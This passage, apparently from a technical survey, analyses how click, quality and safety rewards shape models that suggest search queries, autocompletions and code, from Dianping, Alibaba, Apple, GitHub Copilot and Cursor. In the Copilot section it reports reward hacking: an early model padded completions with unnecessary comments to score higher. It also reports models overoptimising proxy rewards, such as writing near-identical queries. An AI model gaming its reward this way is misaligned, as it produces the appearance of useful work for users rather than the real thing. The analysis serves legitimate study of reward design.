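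A significance test can screen out queries whose click rates are high by chance, but a teaser that reliably draws clicks out of curiosity passes easily. The test also assumes that the app assigned displays at random. A ranking model decides which queries readers see, so two queries under the same post may have had different audiences.

A second reward model judges topic expansion. Outside workers labelled 337,291 pairs of posts and queries, and marked 48.8% of them as going beyond the post. The model agrees with these labels 72.5% of the time, whereas always answering "no" would be right about 51% of the time. Under its instructions, a query that copies the post's title scores 0, and one that would help the reader find out how to make a reservation scores 1. The model must also consider whether the extra information could spark interest, and its instructions mention novel and trending topics.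 A teaser could fit that description, so the two goals overlap more than you would expect from their names. Neither reward model checks whether a query is accurate or leads to good search results.

The combined reward is a weighted geometric mean,

$$r = r_{\text{exp}}^{\alpha}\; r_{\text{ctr}}^{\,1-\alpha},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ favours expansion. Multiplying gives the less reliable judge something close to a veto. If the expansion model wrongly gives a good query 0.05 and its click score is 0.9, the geometric mean at equal weights is 0.21, while the average would be 0.475.

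Multiplying scores also requires a meaningful zero, which a click score learned from pairs does not have. The team does not explain how it rescales click scores to between 0 and 1, a step that determines which queries count as nearly worthless.

### What multiplying changed in training

The team first trains the generator, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba, with SFT on 1.29 million posts and queries from Dianping's logs. It then runs three rounds of DPO. In each round, the model writes eight queries for each of 20,000 posts, and the team trains it on pairs of queries, one with a combined reward above an upper threshold and one with a combined reward below a lower threshold.

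CMAQ also varies the strength of DPO from pair to pair. For a preferred query with reward $r_c$ and a rejected one with reward $r_l$, the usual constant $\beta$ becomes

$$\tilde\beta = 1 + \gamma\,\big(r_c(1 - r_l) - M\big),$$

where $M$ is the average of $r_c(1-r_l)$ over all pairs and $\gamma$ is 0.2. With $M = 0.5$, a clear pair with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 1.06, and a doubtful pair with rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 gets 0.97. The aim is for clear pairs to influence the model more. At the start of a round a pair's influence is proportional to $\tilde\beta$, but with $\gamma$ at 0.2 no pair can count more than 1.25 times as much as another. Later in the round a larger $\tilde\beta$ has the opposite effect, because the loss flattens sooner and the model has less reason to keep moving.

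The team removed parts of the system one at a time, at two settings of $\alpha$. The scores come from the two reward models.

| Version | Clicks, $\alpha=0.4$ | Expansion, $\alpha=0.4$ | Clicks, $\alpha=0.6$ | Expansion, $\alpha=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CMAQ | 6.73 | 0.82 | 5.92 | 0.91 |
| Arithmetic mean instead of geometric | 6.96 | 0.48 | 3.26 | 0.96 |
| Same $\beta$ for every pair | 6.67 | 0.79 | 5.35 | 0.91 |
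| No new queries between rounds | 4.06 | 0.81 | 3.03 | 0.91 |

At $\alpha = 0.4$, switching to the arithmetic mean raised the click score by 3% and cut expansion by 41%. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the arithmetic mean favoured expansion instead, and the click score fell by almost half. Bi and colleagues call this a seesaw effect, which would be expected if the available compromises score poorly on a plain average. The geometric mean gave a balanced result at both settings, which is useful to a team that can't try many weights. An arithmetic mean with $\alpha$ at 0.5 might have found a similar balance, but the paper doesn't report that setting.

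The two models that scored the results in the table also supplied the training reward. The table therefore shows that multiplying balances the two models' scores, without testing whether readers would find clicks and expansion balanced.

Evidence from another product is mixed. *OneTrans-GSR*, ByteDance's system for arranging shopping lists, uses a weighted geometric mean of clicks, orders, sales and repeat purchases. Of the four methods compared, it had the highest predicted gains in orders (31%) and sales (29%). But a method that puts the goals on a common scale before adding them had nearly twice the predicted gain in clicks, 15% against 8%. Geometric averaging does not guarantee improvement on every goal, according to the paper.

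Its way of rescaling scores can make multiplication harsh. For each goal, the worst of the 32 lists sampled for a request scores 0.0001, even if it is only slightly worse than the others. If the four goals had equal weights, coming last on one of them would cut a list's reward by nine-tenths.

### Dianping's live test

The team ran a week-long A/B test on Dianping with about three million posts and more than 20 million displays. Human raters also compared each version's queries with the SFT model's on 200 posts, judging relevance, expansion and spelling. All figures are relative to the SFT model.

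| Version | Live CTR | Rated better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on click pairs | +0.99% | 26% | 54% | 20% |
| DPO on averaged rewards | +1.40% | 28% | 58% | 14% |
| CMAQ | +2.31% | 34% | 57% | 9% |

The version with the most clicks also had the best ratings, and training on clicks alone did not make queries worse. With 200 posts, CMAQ's ratings beat the click-only version's by more than chance would normally produce. Its lead over the version with averaged rewards is less certain.

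The live gains are far smaller than Baidu's 24% to 63%, possibly in part because Dianping's SFT model had already learned from queries with high click-through rates. CMAQ is also only one of several sources of queries for the ranking model, which limits how much a better generator can change the results.

The live result supports CMAQ as a whole, but it is unclear how much of its lead comes from multiplying the scores. The version with averaged rewards was trained on one fixed set of pairs, whereas CMAQ generated new queries in every round. In the offline tests, removing those new queries cut the click score far more than switching to the arithmetic mean at $\alpha = 0.4$. Bi and colleagues also suggest that training for expansion may itself raise clicks. This is possible, but the click-only version differed from the others in both its goal and its training data.

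CMAQ does not include safety among the scores it multiplies. After generation, a separate filter checks every query for language quality, relevance and harmfulness, and removes less than 10% of them. The team also audits samples by hand. They report only a combined figure for all three checks, so it is unclear how many queries were harmful or whether click training made harmful queries more common. The filter helps protect users from harmful queries, but it doesn't train the generator to avoid writing them.

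### ReList: a pass mark and a sum

A year later, in *ReList* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers criticised earlier systems, including Baidu's and ByteDance's, for relying on "superficial" CTR rewards. They also objected that earlier models go straight from context to suggestions without working out what the reader might want. Their proposed model first writes out its reasoning about a post, then lists five queries.

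ReList still uses clicks. Its reward is

$$R = \Phi \cdot \sum_k w_k r_k,$$

where $\Phi$ is 1 if the output has the right format and every query passes a relevance check, and 0 otherwise. The sum has four parts, for the length of the reasoning, the diversity of the list, predicted clicks, and similarity to a past query with a high CTR. Two of the four therefore come from click data. Multiplying by $\Phi$ means that no click score can rescue an irrelevant query, but above that pass mark the goals trade off against each other as in any sum.

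The offline test results depend heavily on the details. Reward models produce the click and relevance scores, and diversity is the average difference in meaning between queries.

| Training | Click score | Diversity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ReList | 5.11 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| No click reward | −1.11 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| No diversity reward | 6.26 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| No relevance check | 4.50 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
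| Click reward on its raw scale | 9.21 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

In the last row, the team kept every reward but stopped squeezing the click score into the range from 0 to 1. The model then wrote five nearly identical queries. This version had the highest click score and tied for the highest relevance, so a team that tracked only those two measures would have judged it the best.

The reason is scale. The squeezing function $\sigma$ turns a click score of 5.1 into 0.994 and a score of 9.2 into 0.9999. On the squeezed scale, moving from the balanced list to the repetitive one gains about 0.006 in clicks and loses 0.55 in diversity, so the move isn't worthwhile. On the raw scale, it gains 4.1 in clicks for the same loss. Much of what keeps ReList from optimising too heavily for clicks is that the reward stops growing once the click score is high. Tripling the weight on the squeezed click reward did far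 less damage, reducing diversity only to 0.45.

ReList's results also depend on averaging click scores across each list. When the team rewarded only the best query, the click score fell to 0.42, because the quality of the other four queries no longer affected the reward.

One published example uses a post about a night market in Beijing. A model trained with DPO to raise the click reward wrote five queries that were all about the market's opening hours. ReList's list covered prices, nearby food and a route map, although two of its five queries were for the same address.

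In a two-week live test covering 15 million posts, CTR rose by 1.05%, and the rate at which people changed their query fell by 0.23%. Fewer query changes may mean that people found what they wanted sooner, which would make this rate one of the few live measures of usefulness in these studies. But the drop is very small, and Bi and colleagues give no error margins. ReList ran as an extra source of queries within the existing system, so the result does not show how it compares with CMAQ. Bi and colleagues report no human ratings or safety measurements.

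### Alibaba: reinforcement learning without a click reward

In *Quality Over Clicks*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) go further and leave clicks out of the reward. Their system, QualEQS, suggests follow-up questions in a shopping assistant. A newly launched assistant has far fewer records than the 20 million that Baidu's predictor learned from. They also argue that people may click a suggestion that the assistant cannot answer or that contains a false claim.

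QualEQS judges each suggestion on three criteria:

- Answerability means that a real shopper might ask the question and the assistant could handle it. A question about tomorrow's rain fails.
- Factuality rules out impossible claims, such as an iPhone 15 for one Philippine peso.
- Information gain requires the suggestion to add something to the request. After "I want to buy a router", a question about Xiaomi routers under 2,500 pesos with Wi-Fi 6 passes, and "Can you recommend a router?" fails.

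The reward for a list of $k$ suggestions is

$$r_{\text{list}} = r_{\text{format}} \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_{\text{ans}}(s_i)\, r_{\text{fact}}(s_i)\, r_{\text{info}}(s_i).$$

Under the published prompt, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters judges whether each suggestion breaks a rule. With pass-or-fail scores, the product is 1 only if a suggestion meets all three criteria. But the reward is averaged across suggestions, so a list with two good suggestions and one false one still earns two-thirds of the maximum.

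These criteria are proxies too. The judge's prompt does not include the shop's catalogue, so a question about a router that nobody sells could pass as answerable. A generator could also learn to add a brand and a price to every question, because the rules for information gain reward such details. The *Rubric Dropout* experiments described earlier found overoptimisation with rewards that were also based on written criteria.

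Multiplying the scores also makes failures of the judge harmful. If a request to the judge still fails after three retries, the system assigns a reward of 0, which the team describes as neutral. But 0 is the lowest reward on this scale, so a network fault trains the model as if all its suggestions had been bad. This should be rare, as only about 1.8% of requests failed.

### Mining hard cases

To find useful training examples without clicks, the team lets the model write suggestions for conversations in which nobody clicked. It then measures how much their scores differ, using the variance

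$$u = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r(s_i) - \bar r\big)^2,$$

where $r(s_i)$ is the product for one suggestion and $\bar r$ is the average. Three suggestions that score 1, 0 and 0 give a variance of 0.22. The conversations with the highest variance go into the next round of RL.

Three suggestions that all score 0 have zero variance, just like three perfect ones, so the method finds conversations in which the model sometimes succeeds and skips those in which it always fails. This wastes little training time, since RL learns from differences between attempts, but it leaves the worst cases uncorrected. In ReList, when all of the generator's attempts at a post score badly, a larger model rewrites them and the generator learns from the corrected version.

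The team tested each stage on 500 shopping queries, with another Qwen model as the judge. Strict accuracy is the share of queries for which every suggestion meets all three criteria.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Suggestions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted only | 36.7% | 53.2% |
| SFT on clicked lists | 50.5% | 68.8% |
| RL on quality, without SFT | 51.9% | 71.0% |
| SFT, then RL on quality | 76.9% | 85.4% |
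| Further RL with all unclicked conversations | 81.6% | 88.4% |
| Further RL with hard cases only (QualEQS) | 86.1% | 90.6% |

QualEQS also beat larger commercial models that the team prompted without further training. The best of these reached 75.4%. The team credits the last 9.2 points of QualEQS's improvement to mining hard cases, but the table suggests that about half of that gain came from training on more conversations and half from choosing the hard ones.

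### Does quality beat clicks?

In the live test, QualEQS raised total chat activity by 6.81% over an RL baseline. The number of buyers rose by 6.24%, orders by 8.47% and the value of sales by 12.81%. The paper gives no error margins, test length or number of users.

Despite its title, *Quality Over Clicks* did not compare a quality reward with a click reward, because no version in the study learned from a click reward. The live test's baseline was another model trained with RL, and in the offline comparisons all the RL models learned from the quality reward. If the live baseline did too, the test shows the benefit of further training on hard cases, not of replacing clicks with quality.

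Sun and colleagues at Alibaba also report a strong correlation between strict accuracy and live engagement, but it is based on three groups of users. Even if the two measures were unrelated, they would rank three groups in the same order one time in six, so the correlation is weak evidence that strict accuracy predicts live success.

The offline scores are not fully independent of the training either, because the judge that supplied the reward and the judge that graded the results are both Qwen models applying the same three criteria. The team found 90.4% agreement between the second judge and human annotators on 500 suggestions, but the significance of that figure depends on how many of the suggestions were good. If the annotators passed about 90% of them, roughly the pass rate that the judge gave the final model, then a judge that passed everything would have agreed with them about as often.

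The study also measures success partly by engagement. Its chat figure counts every message and reply, so it rises both when people enjoy the conversation and when they have to ask again. Purchases are a better sign that shoppers got what they came for, but they also reflect the seller's interests. Sales grew faster than orders, so the average order was worth about 4% more. Shoppers may have found products that suited them better, or they may simply have spent more than they would have otherwise.

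Clicked lists also helped raise the quality scores. SFT on them raised strict accuracy by about 14 points before any RL, and accuracy after RL was 76.9% with this step and 51.9% without it. Most of the gain was in answerability, where the share of passing suggestions rose from 62.1% to 82.3%. The clicks themselves may not have caused the gain, because the lists may have taught the model the right style whether or not anyone had clicked them. Training on unclicked lists in the same way would have tested this.

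Liu and colleagues' test at Alibaba's Qwen unit is still the closest to a direct comparison. When they removed the click reward, human ratings fell about as much as when they removed the written criteria.

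## Apple: query completion trained for several goals, including safety

Apple's engineers trained a model to complete half-typed searches in a mobile app store and made safety one of six goals in its reward. The reward adds the six scores, as ByteDance's reward for Cici does. The alternative is to make safety a condition that a list of completions must meet before its other scores count.

### When the search box makes the accusation

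A search box that completes queries shows people words they have not typed. If someone types a company's name and the box adds "scam", they see the accusation even if they never run the search. Completions can also be sexual, point towards something dangerous, or name a thing that does not exist. BBC's *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report* reports that the campaign group Global Witness set up four accounts posing as 13-year-olds and received sexually explicit search suggestions with the safety settings on.

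One documented example of a damaging accusation is in *Wolf River Google AI Lawsuit* (2025), a court complaint against Google by the Minnesota solar contractor Wolf River Electric. It lists five completions that Google offered after the firm's name, including "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" and "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement". People who chose these got an AI-written answer that said the state's attorney general had sued the firm. According to the complaint, that was false, and the attorney general's 2022 announcement named other companies. Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong* reports that customers cancelled contracts after reading on Google that the firm had settled such a case.

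A model generated the false answer, but the five completions probably came from past searches. Google's help page says predictions reflect real searches but may also include words predicted from patterns across the web, so the completions' origin is uncertain. Searching for a firm's name plus "lawsuit" is an ordinary precaution before signing a contract. If enough customers do this, autocomplete can suggest the phrase to other people, who may take it as a hint that a lawsuit exists. Each click on the suggestion adds another search to the log, and a model trained on clicks would learn that the phrase attracts them. *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* describes a similar German case, in which autocomplete suggested "scam" after a publisher's name and the AI summary wrongly confirmed it.

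### Writing the list from retrieved evidence

*Unifying Ranking and Generation in Query Auto-Completion* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Apple's system. When a user types a prefix, the system looks up past queries that began the same way and searches the catalogue for matching apps. It puts both into a prompt, along with app descriptions, ratings and each query's conversion rate (how often it led to an action such as a download). The generator then writes up to ten completions in one pass. For the prefix "apps take me to the moo", query logs may contain nothing useful, and an unaided language model might invent an app. Apple's generator suggests real moon simulations and space exploration apps.

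A large generator writes lists of completions for popular prefixes in advance, and the system stores them. A smaller one handles rare prefixes live, in roughly a tenth of a second. Training for both starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 50,000 lists written by a larger teacher model. The team first fine-tuned the teacher on some human-labelled examples and on its own lists, which it had revised after a critic model pointed out faults.

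### Six goals and one total

The second training stage is DPO on pairs of lists. Six scores decide which list in a pair is better:

| Goal | How the team scores it |
|---|---|
| Relevance | A model trained on human judgements rates each suggestion, with higher positions counting more |
| Safety | A classifier trained on human labels marks each suggestion safe or unsafe, and one unsafe suggestion makes the list unsafe |
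| Engagement | Past conversion rates, both for the query after this prefix and for the query in general |
| Catalogue grounding | A rule runs each suggestion through the live search engine and requires acceptable results |
| Context grounding | A language model votes several times on whether the retrieved evidence supports the suggestion |
| Diversity | A formula measures how much the suggestions' search results differ |

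The diversity formula compares search results, so it can catch repeated meaning that word overlap misses. Catalogue grounding only checks that a search finds something, so "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" would pass in a general search engine.

The total reward for a list $S$ after prefix $p$ is

$$R(p,S) = I_{\text{format}}(S)\,\sum_{j=1}^{6} w_j R_j(p,S),$$

where $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the right layout and 0 otherwise. A missing tag therefore cancels the whole reward, whereas an unsafe suggestion only lowers one term of the sum.

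To build training pairs, the team samples several lists per prefix, keeps pairs whose totals differ by at least 0.08 to 0.10, and typically uses the four with the largest differences. When goals conflict, only the totals matter. If the six weights were equal and added up to 1, an unsafe suggestion would lower a list's total by 0.17. The list could still be preferred if its other five scores added up to about 1.5 points more than the other list's, though that would be rare. But if safety had a weight of only 0.05, two lists that differed only in safety would never form a pair, because their totals would be too close. Yuan and colleagues do not give the weights, which they tune to business needs and user experience.

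### Results by goal

The team tested each version on 50,000 prefixes from real traffic, weighted by how often people type them. Coverage is the share of prefixes that get any suggestion, and the two grounding columns give the share of lists with at least one ungrounded suggestion.

| Version | Coverage | Relevance | Unsafe lists | Engagement | Catalogue failures | Context failures | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
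| Older ranking system | 84.6% | 0.646 | 0.37% | – | 0.28% | – | 72.6 |
| Ranking plus simple generator | 97.7% | 0.685 | 0.79% | +14.5% | 0.67% | – | 77.0 |
| Large, SFT only | 93.8% | 0.685 | 1.01% | +2.4% | 3.96% | 9.7% | 75.8 |
| Large, DPO without engagement | 93.1% | 0.690 | 0.64% | −1.3% | 0.56% | 10.5% | 74.1 |
| Large, all six goals | 93.0% | 0.687 | 0.65% | +6.6% | 0.49% | 9.4% | 74.1 |
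| Small, DPO without engagement | 93.5% | 0.687 | 0.77% | −6.2% | 0.64% | 14.9% | 73.6 |
| Small, all six goals | 93.7% | 0.682 | 0.72% | +16.3% | 0.59% | 15.9% | 74.2 |

(Yuan and colleagues define the engagement figure as the share of prefixes on which a version beats the older system. A share cannot be negative, so the column probably shows wins minus losses.)

DPO cut the large model's unsafe lists by more than a third and its catalogue failures by six-sevenths. Even so, the final models produced nearly twice as many unsafe lists as the older ranking system. This may be partly because they answer prefixes that the older system left blank. Those extra prefixes could explain the large model's whole increase if about 3.3% of their lists were unsafe, which is possible for rare and misspelled input, but the paper does not report their unsafe rate separately. The classifier used to count unsafe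 lists also supplied the training reward, and the paper does not report its accuracy. Because the measured rates are below 1%, classifier errors could account for much of them.

DPO involved a trade-off between engagement and the other goals. Training without an engagement reward made unsafe lists rarer but lowered engagement below the SFT model's level. Adding the reward restored engagement and hardly changed the other automatic scores.

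Human raters compared lists of suggestions side by side, scoring 0 for no preference, 1 for a slight one and 2 for a strong one. The version trained without the engagement reward scored highest (+0.69), followed by the SFT-only version (+0.5) and the full version (+0.40). Ratings of single suggestions were almost identical with and without the engagement reward (0.699 and 0.698), so the raters seem to have disliked something about the lists as a whole that none of the six scores captured. Yuan and colleagues call this a mild trade-off, but they give no sample sizes or error margins, so the gap may be partly chance. The test also understates the influence of engagement, because every version's prompt included past conversion rates.

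In a live test on 10% of traffic, users of the full version typed 5.44% fewer characters and accepted 3.46% more suggestions. Less typing is better evidence of usefulness than clicks alone, though people may have settled for a completion that was close enough. The paper reports no live figures for safety, grounding or diversity. The team tested only this version live, not the one that raters preferred, so it is unknown how much of the gain required the engagement reward.

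### Safety as a term or as a condition

Three hypothetical lists of completions for the same prefix can be scored by a weighted sum or under a hard safety condition. List A contains a harmful completion that attracts clicks. List B is safe but dull. List C is safe and appealing, but the classifier wrongly flags it. The weighted sum gives relevance and engagement a weight of 0.4 each and safety a weight of 0.2. Under the hard condition, a flagged list scores zero, and any other list scores the average of its relevance and engagement.

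| List | Relevance | Engagement | Safety score | Weighted sum | Hard condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| B: safe, dull | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| C: safe, wrongly flagged | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.68 | 0 |

The sum ranks A first, and its lead over B is large enough that Apple's rule would train the model to prefer A. The condition ranks B first but also discards C, the best list for the user. Neither method can distinguish A from C by safety, because the classifier gave them the same safety score.

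A team that uses a weighted sum can get the same ordering of safe and unsafe lists as the other method by giving safety a large enough weight. If that weight rises above about 0.29, with the rest split equally, B scores higher than A. Above 0.5, no flagged list can score higher than an unflagged one, as long as all scores lie between 0 and 1. The ordering is kept only if the team knows how large the weight must be and keeps it there when it tunes the other weights.

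Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, built a reward on the second principle for SearchLLM, which writes answers to searches on the Chinese social platform RedNote. Nine "bottom-line" criteria cover factual accuracy, basic quality and format. Eleven behavioural criteria cover matters such as using relevant evidence and putting the main answer first. Rules and language-model judges score them all, without a click reward. The total is

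$$R = B \cdot U, \qquad B = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{9} \frac{s_i + 0.01}{1.01}\right)^{1/9},$$

where the $s_i$ are the bottom-line scores and $U$ is a weighted average of the behavioural ones. $B$ is close to a geometric mean, and the added 0.01 keeps training stable when a score is zero.

The formula only reduces the reward when an answer fails a bottom-line criterion, although Wu and colleagues describe these criteria as hard constraints. An answer that fails one criterion completely and passes the other eight keeps 60% of its reward. It would keep up to 95% in a plain average of all 20 criteria, so the gate is much stricter than an average. If safety were one of nine such criteria in the example above, list A's reward would be 0.54, still higher than list B's 0.50. If the gate contained only the safety score, A's reward would be about 0.01.

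The team trained one model with the gate and another with a weighted sum of the same scores:

| Group of criteria | SFT | Weighted sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy (bottom line) | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Basic quality (bottom line) | 0.968 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Format (bottom line) | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Answering the query | 0.917 | 0.964 | 0.996 |
| Use of evidence | 0.581 | 0.586 | 0.709 |
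| Richness | 0.922 | 0.974 | 0.983 |
| Usability | 0.794 | 0.860 | 0.910 |

The gate did better in six of the seven groups. The sum still improved all three bottom-line groups over SFT, so these final scores show little sign that it lets the model sacrifice bottom-line standards for easier gains, as Wu and colleagues argue. The gate's largest advantage was in the use of evidence, which it does not cover. Perhaps a model that must avoid false claims learns to choose its sources more carefully.

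The same reward system trained the models and produced these scores. Human experts also favoured the gated model in a blind comparison of answers to 1,000 queries. In the live test, users spent over five seconds on the answer in 1.03% more sessions, and 2.81% fewer users searched again straight away. The live test compared the gated model with the SFT model, so it cannot show whether the gate was better than a sum.

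SearchLLM also provides limited evidence about safety. Wu and colleagues call safety a bottom-line requirement, but none of the nine published criteria deals specifically with harmful content. The results support gating for accuracy and format, but the effect of gating on defamatory or dangerous text remains untested.

### What a strict condition suppresses

Because unsafe completions are rare, even a good classifier can block more safe lists of completions than unsafe ones. Suppose 1% of lists are unsafe, and a classifier blocks 90% of them along with 2% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 lists, it blocks 90 unsafe ones and 198 safe ones. The labels used to train such a classifier are also uncertain, because people assess potential harms differently, as *When Are Search Completion Suggestions Problematic?* notes.

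A condition in the reward only changes what the model tends to write. The video app Kuaishou also applies one to the output. In *Personalized Query Auto-Completion for Long and Short-Term Interests with Adaptive Detoxification Generation*, the model ranks a "reject" marker among its completions, and the system discards everything ranked below it. The model learns where to place the marker from a classifier, with a threshold chosen to keep both precision and recall above 90%. If both were exactly 90%, one in ten rejections would be a mistake and one in ten bad completions would get through.

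With this method, the rate of lists containing a toxic completion, adjusted for list length, fell from 19.3% to 6.6%. "Toxic" here includes misspellings, so not all of this improvement concerns safety. The share of cases in which the list included the query the user wanted fell from 31.7% to 29.4% overall, and from 13.6% to 4.2% on toxic prefixes. These losses overstate the harm to users, because the team meant to block some of the wanted queries. Live click-through rate still rose by 4.08%, but the same release also made completions more personal, which may account for some of the rise.

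Wrongly suppressing suggestions can also cause harm. After the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, Google's search box failed to suggest searches about it. PolitiFact's *Are Google, Meta AI hiding Trump information* reports that Google blamed out-of-date protections against predictions about political violence. Google also said that "no manual action was taken", according to ABC News' *Google autocomplete results around Trump lead to claims of election interference*, but Trump and members of Congress had already spread the accusation that the company was interfering in the election.

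Blocking all suggestions after a sensitive prefix can do the most harm when the user is in distress. When a user types "i feel deep depression", Apple's system suggests mental health support and crisis hotlines. Kuaishou's system shows nothing after sexual and political prefixes, and a similar rule for distress would remove those helpful suggestions. Checking each completion separately could keep the hotlines and block harmful text, provided the classifier can distinguish the two when both contain the same alarming words.

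## GitHub Copilot and Cursor: accepted code as the click

GitHub Copilot and Cursor, two widely used coding assistants, suggest code in the editor, and the developer presses Tab to accept it. That keypress is equivalent to a click. The editor can also record whether the developer later keeps, edits or deletes the code, which a log of clicks alone leaves out. GitHub uses this longer record to choose between models, while Cursor trains its model on accepted and rejected suggestions.

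### Why acceptance rates favour short suggestions

The acceptance rate is the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown. Suppose a model gets each line right 80% of the time, independently, and developers accept a suggestion only if every line is right. They will accept 80% of one-line suggestions and 33% of five-line ones. But each five-line suggestion yields 1.6 accepted lines on average, compared with 0.8 for a one-line suggestion. A team that maximised the acceptance rate would therefore choose the less useful one-line version. It could raise the rate further by suggesting only closing brackets, which are easy to predict.

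GitHub's *The road to better completions*, from October 2025, acknowledges this problem. GitHub built the original Copilot to maximise acceptance rate, and found that this could favour many simple, short suggestions. It now also measures "accepted and retained characters", the amount of suggested text that developers accept and leave in their code. If someone accepts 200 characters and then deletes 150, the new measure counts 50, while the acceptance rate treats the suggestion as a full success. GitHub does not say how long the text must stay, or whether it averages over suggestions or over users.

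Counting characters has the opposite bias. In the example above, accepted lines peak at a length of four or five because one wrong line gets the whole suggestion rejected, but a harmless comment adds characters with almost no risk of rejection. During RL, an early version of GitHub's model started writing longer completions with too many comments. GitHub called this reward hacking and penalised unnecessary comments. GitHub does not say which part of the reward caused the padding, so the count of retained characters may not have been the cause.

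### How GitHub trained and tested the model

The engineers first trained a base model on code from nearly 10 million repositories in more than 600 programming languages. They then used supervised fine-tuning on synthetic examples to teach it to fill the gap at the cursor, a task in which chat models tend to repeat the code before the gap or overwrite the code after it. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward code that was valid, relevant to the file and likely to save the developer effort.

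GitHub mentions no reward based on user logs. It uses retained characters only at the last stage, when an A/B test decides whether to release a model. By then, GitHub has run the candidate's code against real test suites, had a language model grade its output, and had its own developers try it. Choosing among a few finished models optimises for the user signal much less strongly than RL would, which leaves less room for overoptimisation.

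GitHub reports that the new model brought 20% more accepted and retained characters, a 12% higher acceptance rate and 35% lower latency, but gives no baselines or error margins. If the first two figures are both averages per suggestion shown, each accepted suggestion left only about 7% more text than before, and most of the gain in retained characters came from more frequent acceptance. Lower latency may explain part of the higher acceptance rate, since a slow suggestion can arrive after the developer has typed past it.

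A later Copilot test shows how imprecise these live measures can be. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports an A/B test in which two models replaced three. The test found no statistically significant fall in accepted suggestions or in accepted and retained characters. But the estimated change in accepted suggestions was −2.6%, plus or minus 9.4 percentage points, a range that runs from a 12% loss to a 7% gain.

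### Rewarding silence

Cursor's Tab model predicts a developer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Often the code so far gives too little information to guess what comes next, and a wrong guess is distracting. In 2025 Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how they trained the model to hold back. Their simplified reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

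$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so silence is better. More generally, rewards of $1-t$ for acceptance and $-t$ for rejection set the threshold at $t$. If rejection cost nothing, the model would gain by always suggesting something.

The threshold sets how heavily rejected suggestions count against accepted ones. At 25%, three rejections cancel out one acceptance. Cursor's engineers have to choose this weight because the log does not record how much an unwanted suggestion distracts the programmer. The reward they use in production also depends on the size of the suggestion and the chance to offer further edits elsewhere in the code.

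Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis which found that Copilot used a separate filter, a small model that scored each situation using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed no suggestion. Cursor instead wanted the Tab model to learn when not to make a suggestion, since it already had a detailed representation of the code.

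GitHub also trained its next-edit model, which proposes changes anywhere in a file, to sometimes suggest nothing. The first version, trained on finished code changes, suggested too few edits to half-written code. GitHub trained later versions on recorded editing sessions, and then with reinforcement learning in which a language model graded the suggestions. When developers complained of too many suggestions, the team added training examples in which the right answer was no edit.

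Both companies report large gains in acceptance, and the figures come only from them. The last column estimates the total number of accepted suggestions by multiplying the first two changes, assuming that the model had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions.

| Release (2025) | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
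| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |

In the last three rows, the acceptance rate rose by about a quarter, but developers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, so the higher rate does not mean that the models supplied more useful code. The benefit was fewer interruptions. GitHub's users also hid suggestions 20% less often in May and 26% less often in November.

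JetBrains, another maker of code editors, tested withholding some completions without changing the model that writes them. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that filtering completions raised acceptance rates by 33% to 48% in three programming languages. The share of all code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%, but with fewer than 300 users per language, the drops were not statistically significant. In a larger test with about 3,500 users, a model that decided when to request a completion raised acceptance by 2.7% and lowered the share of code from completions by 2.4%, so acceptance can rise even as the tool writes slightly less of the code.

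### Fresh data from the current model

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, which makes each choice more or less likely in proportion to its reward. In standard notation, the update follows

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\,R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big],$$

where $s$ is the state of the code, $a$ is a suggestion or silence, $R$ is the reward and $\theta$ stands for the weights of the model $\pi_\theta$. The average on the right is over choices made by the current model. After one update, the existing log comes from the previous model, so it contains too few examples of whatever the new model has started to do. Cursor therefore releases the updated model to users and collects their reactions before the next update. Each cycle takes one and a half to two hours.

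This greatly reduces the distribution shift that affected Baidu's click predictor, because real developers, rather than a predictor, respond to the current model's suggestions. If an update produces a new kind of bad suggestion, rejections start to make it less likely within hours. Suggestions that developers accept and later regret remain a problem, as with clicks, because two hours is long enough to observe a keypress or a quick deletion, but not a bug that someone finds the following week.

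*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which carries out whole tasks. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These are again the vendor's own figures.

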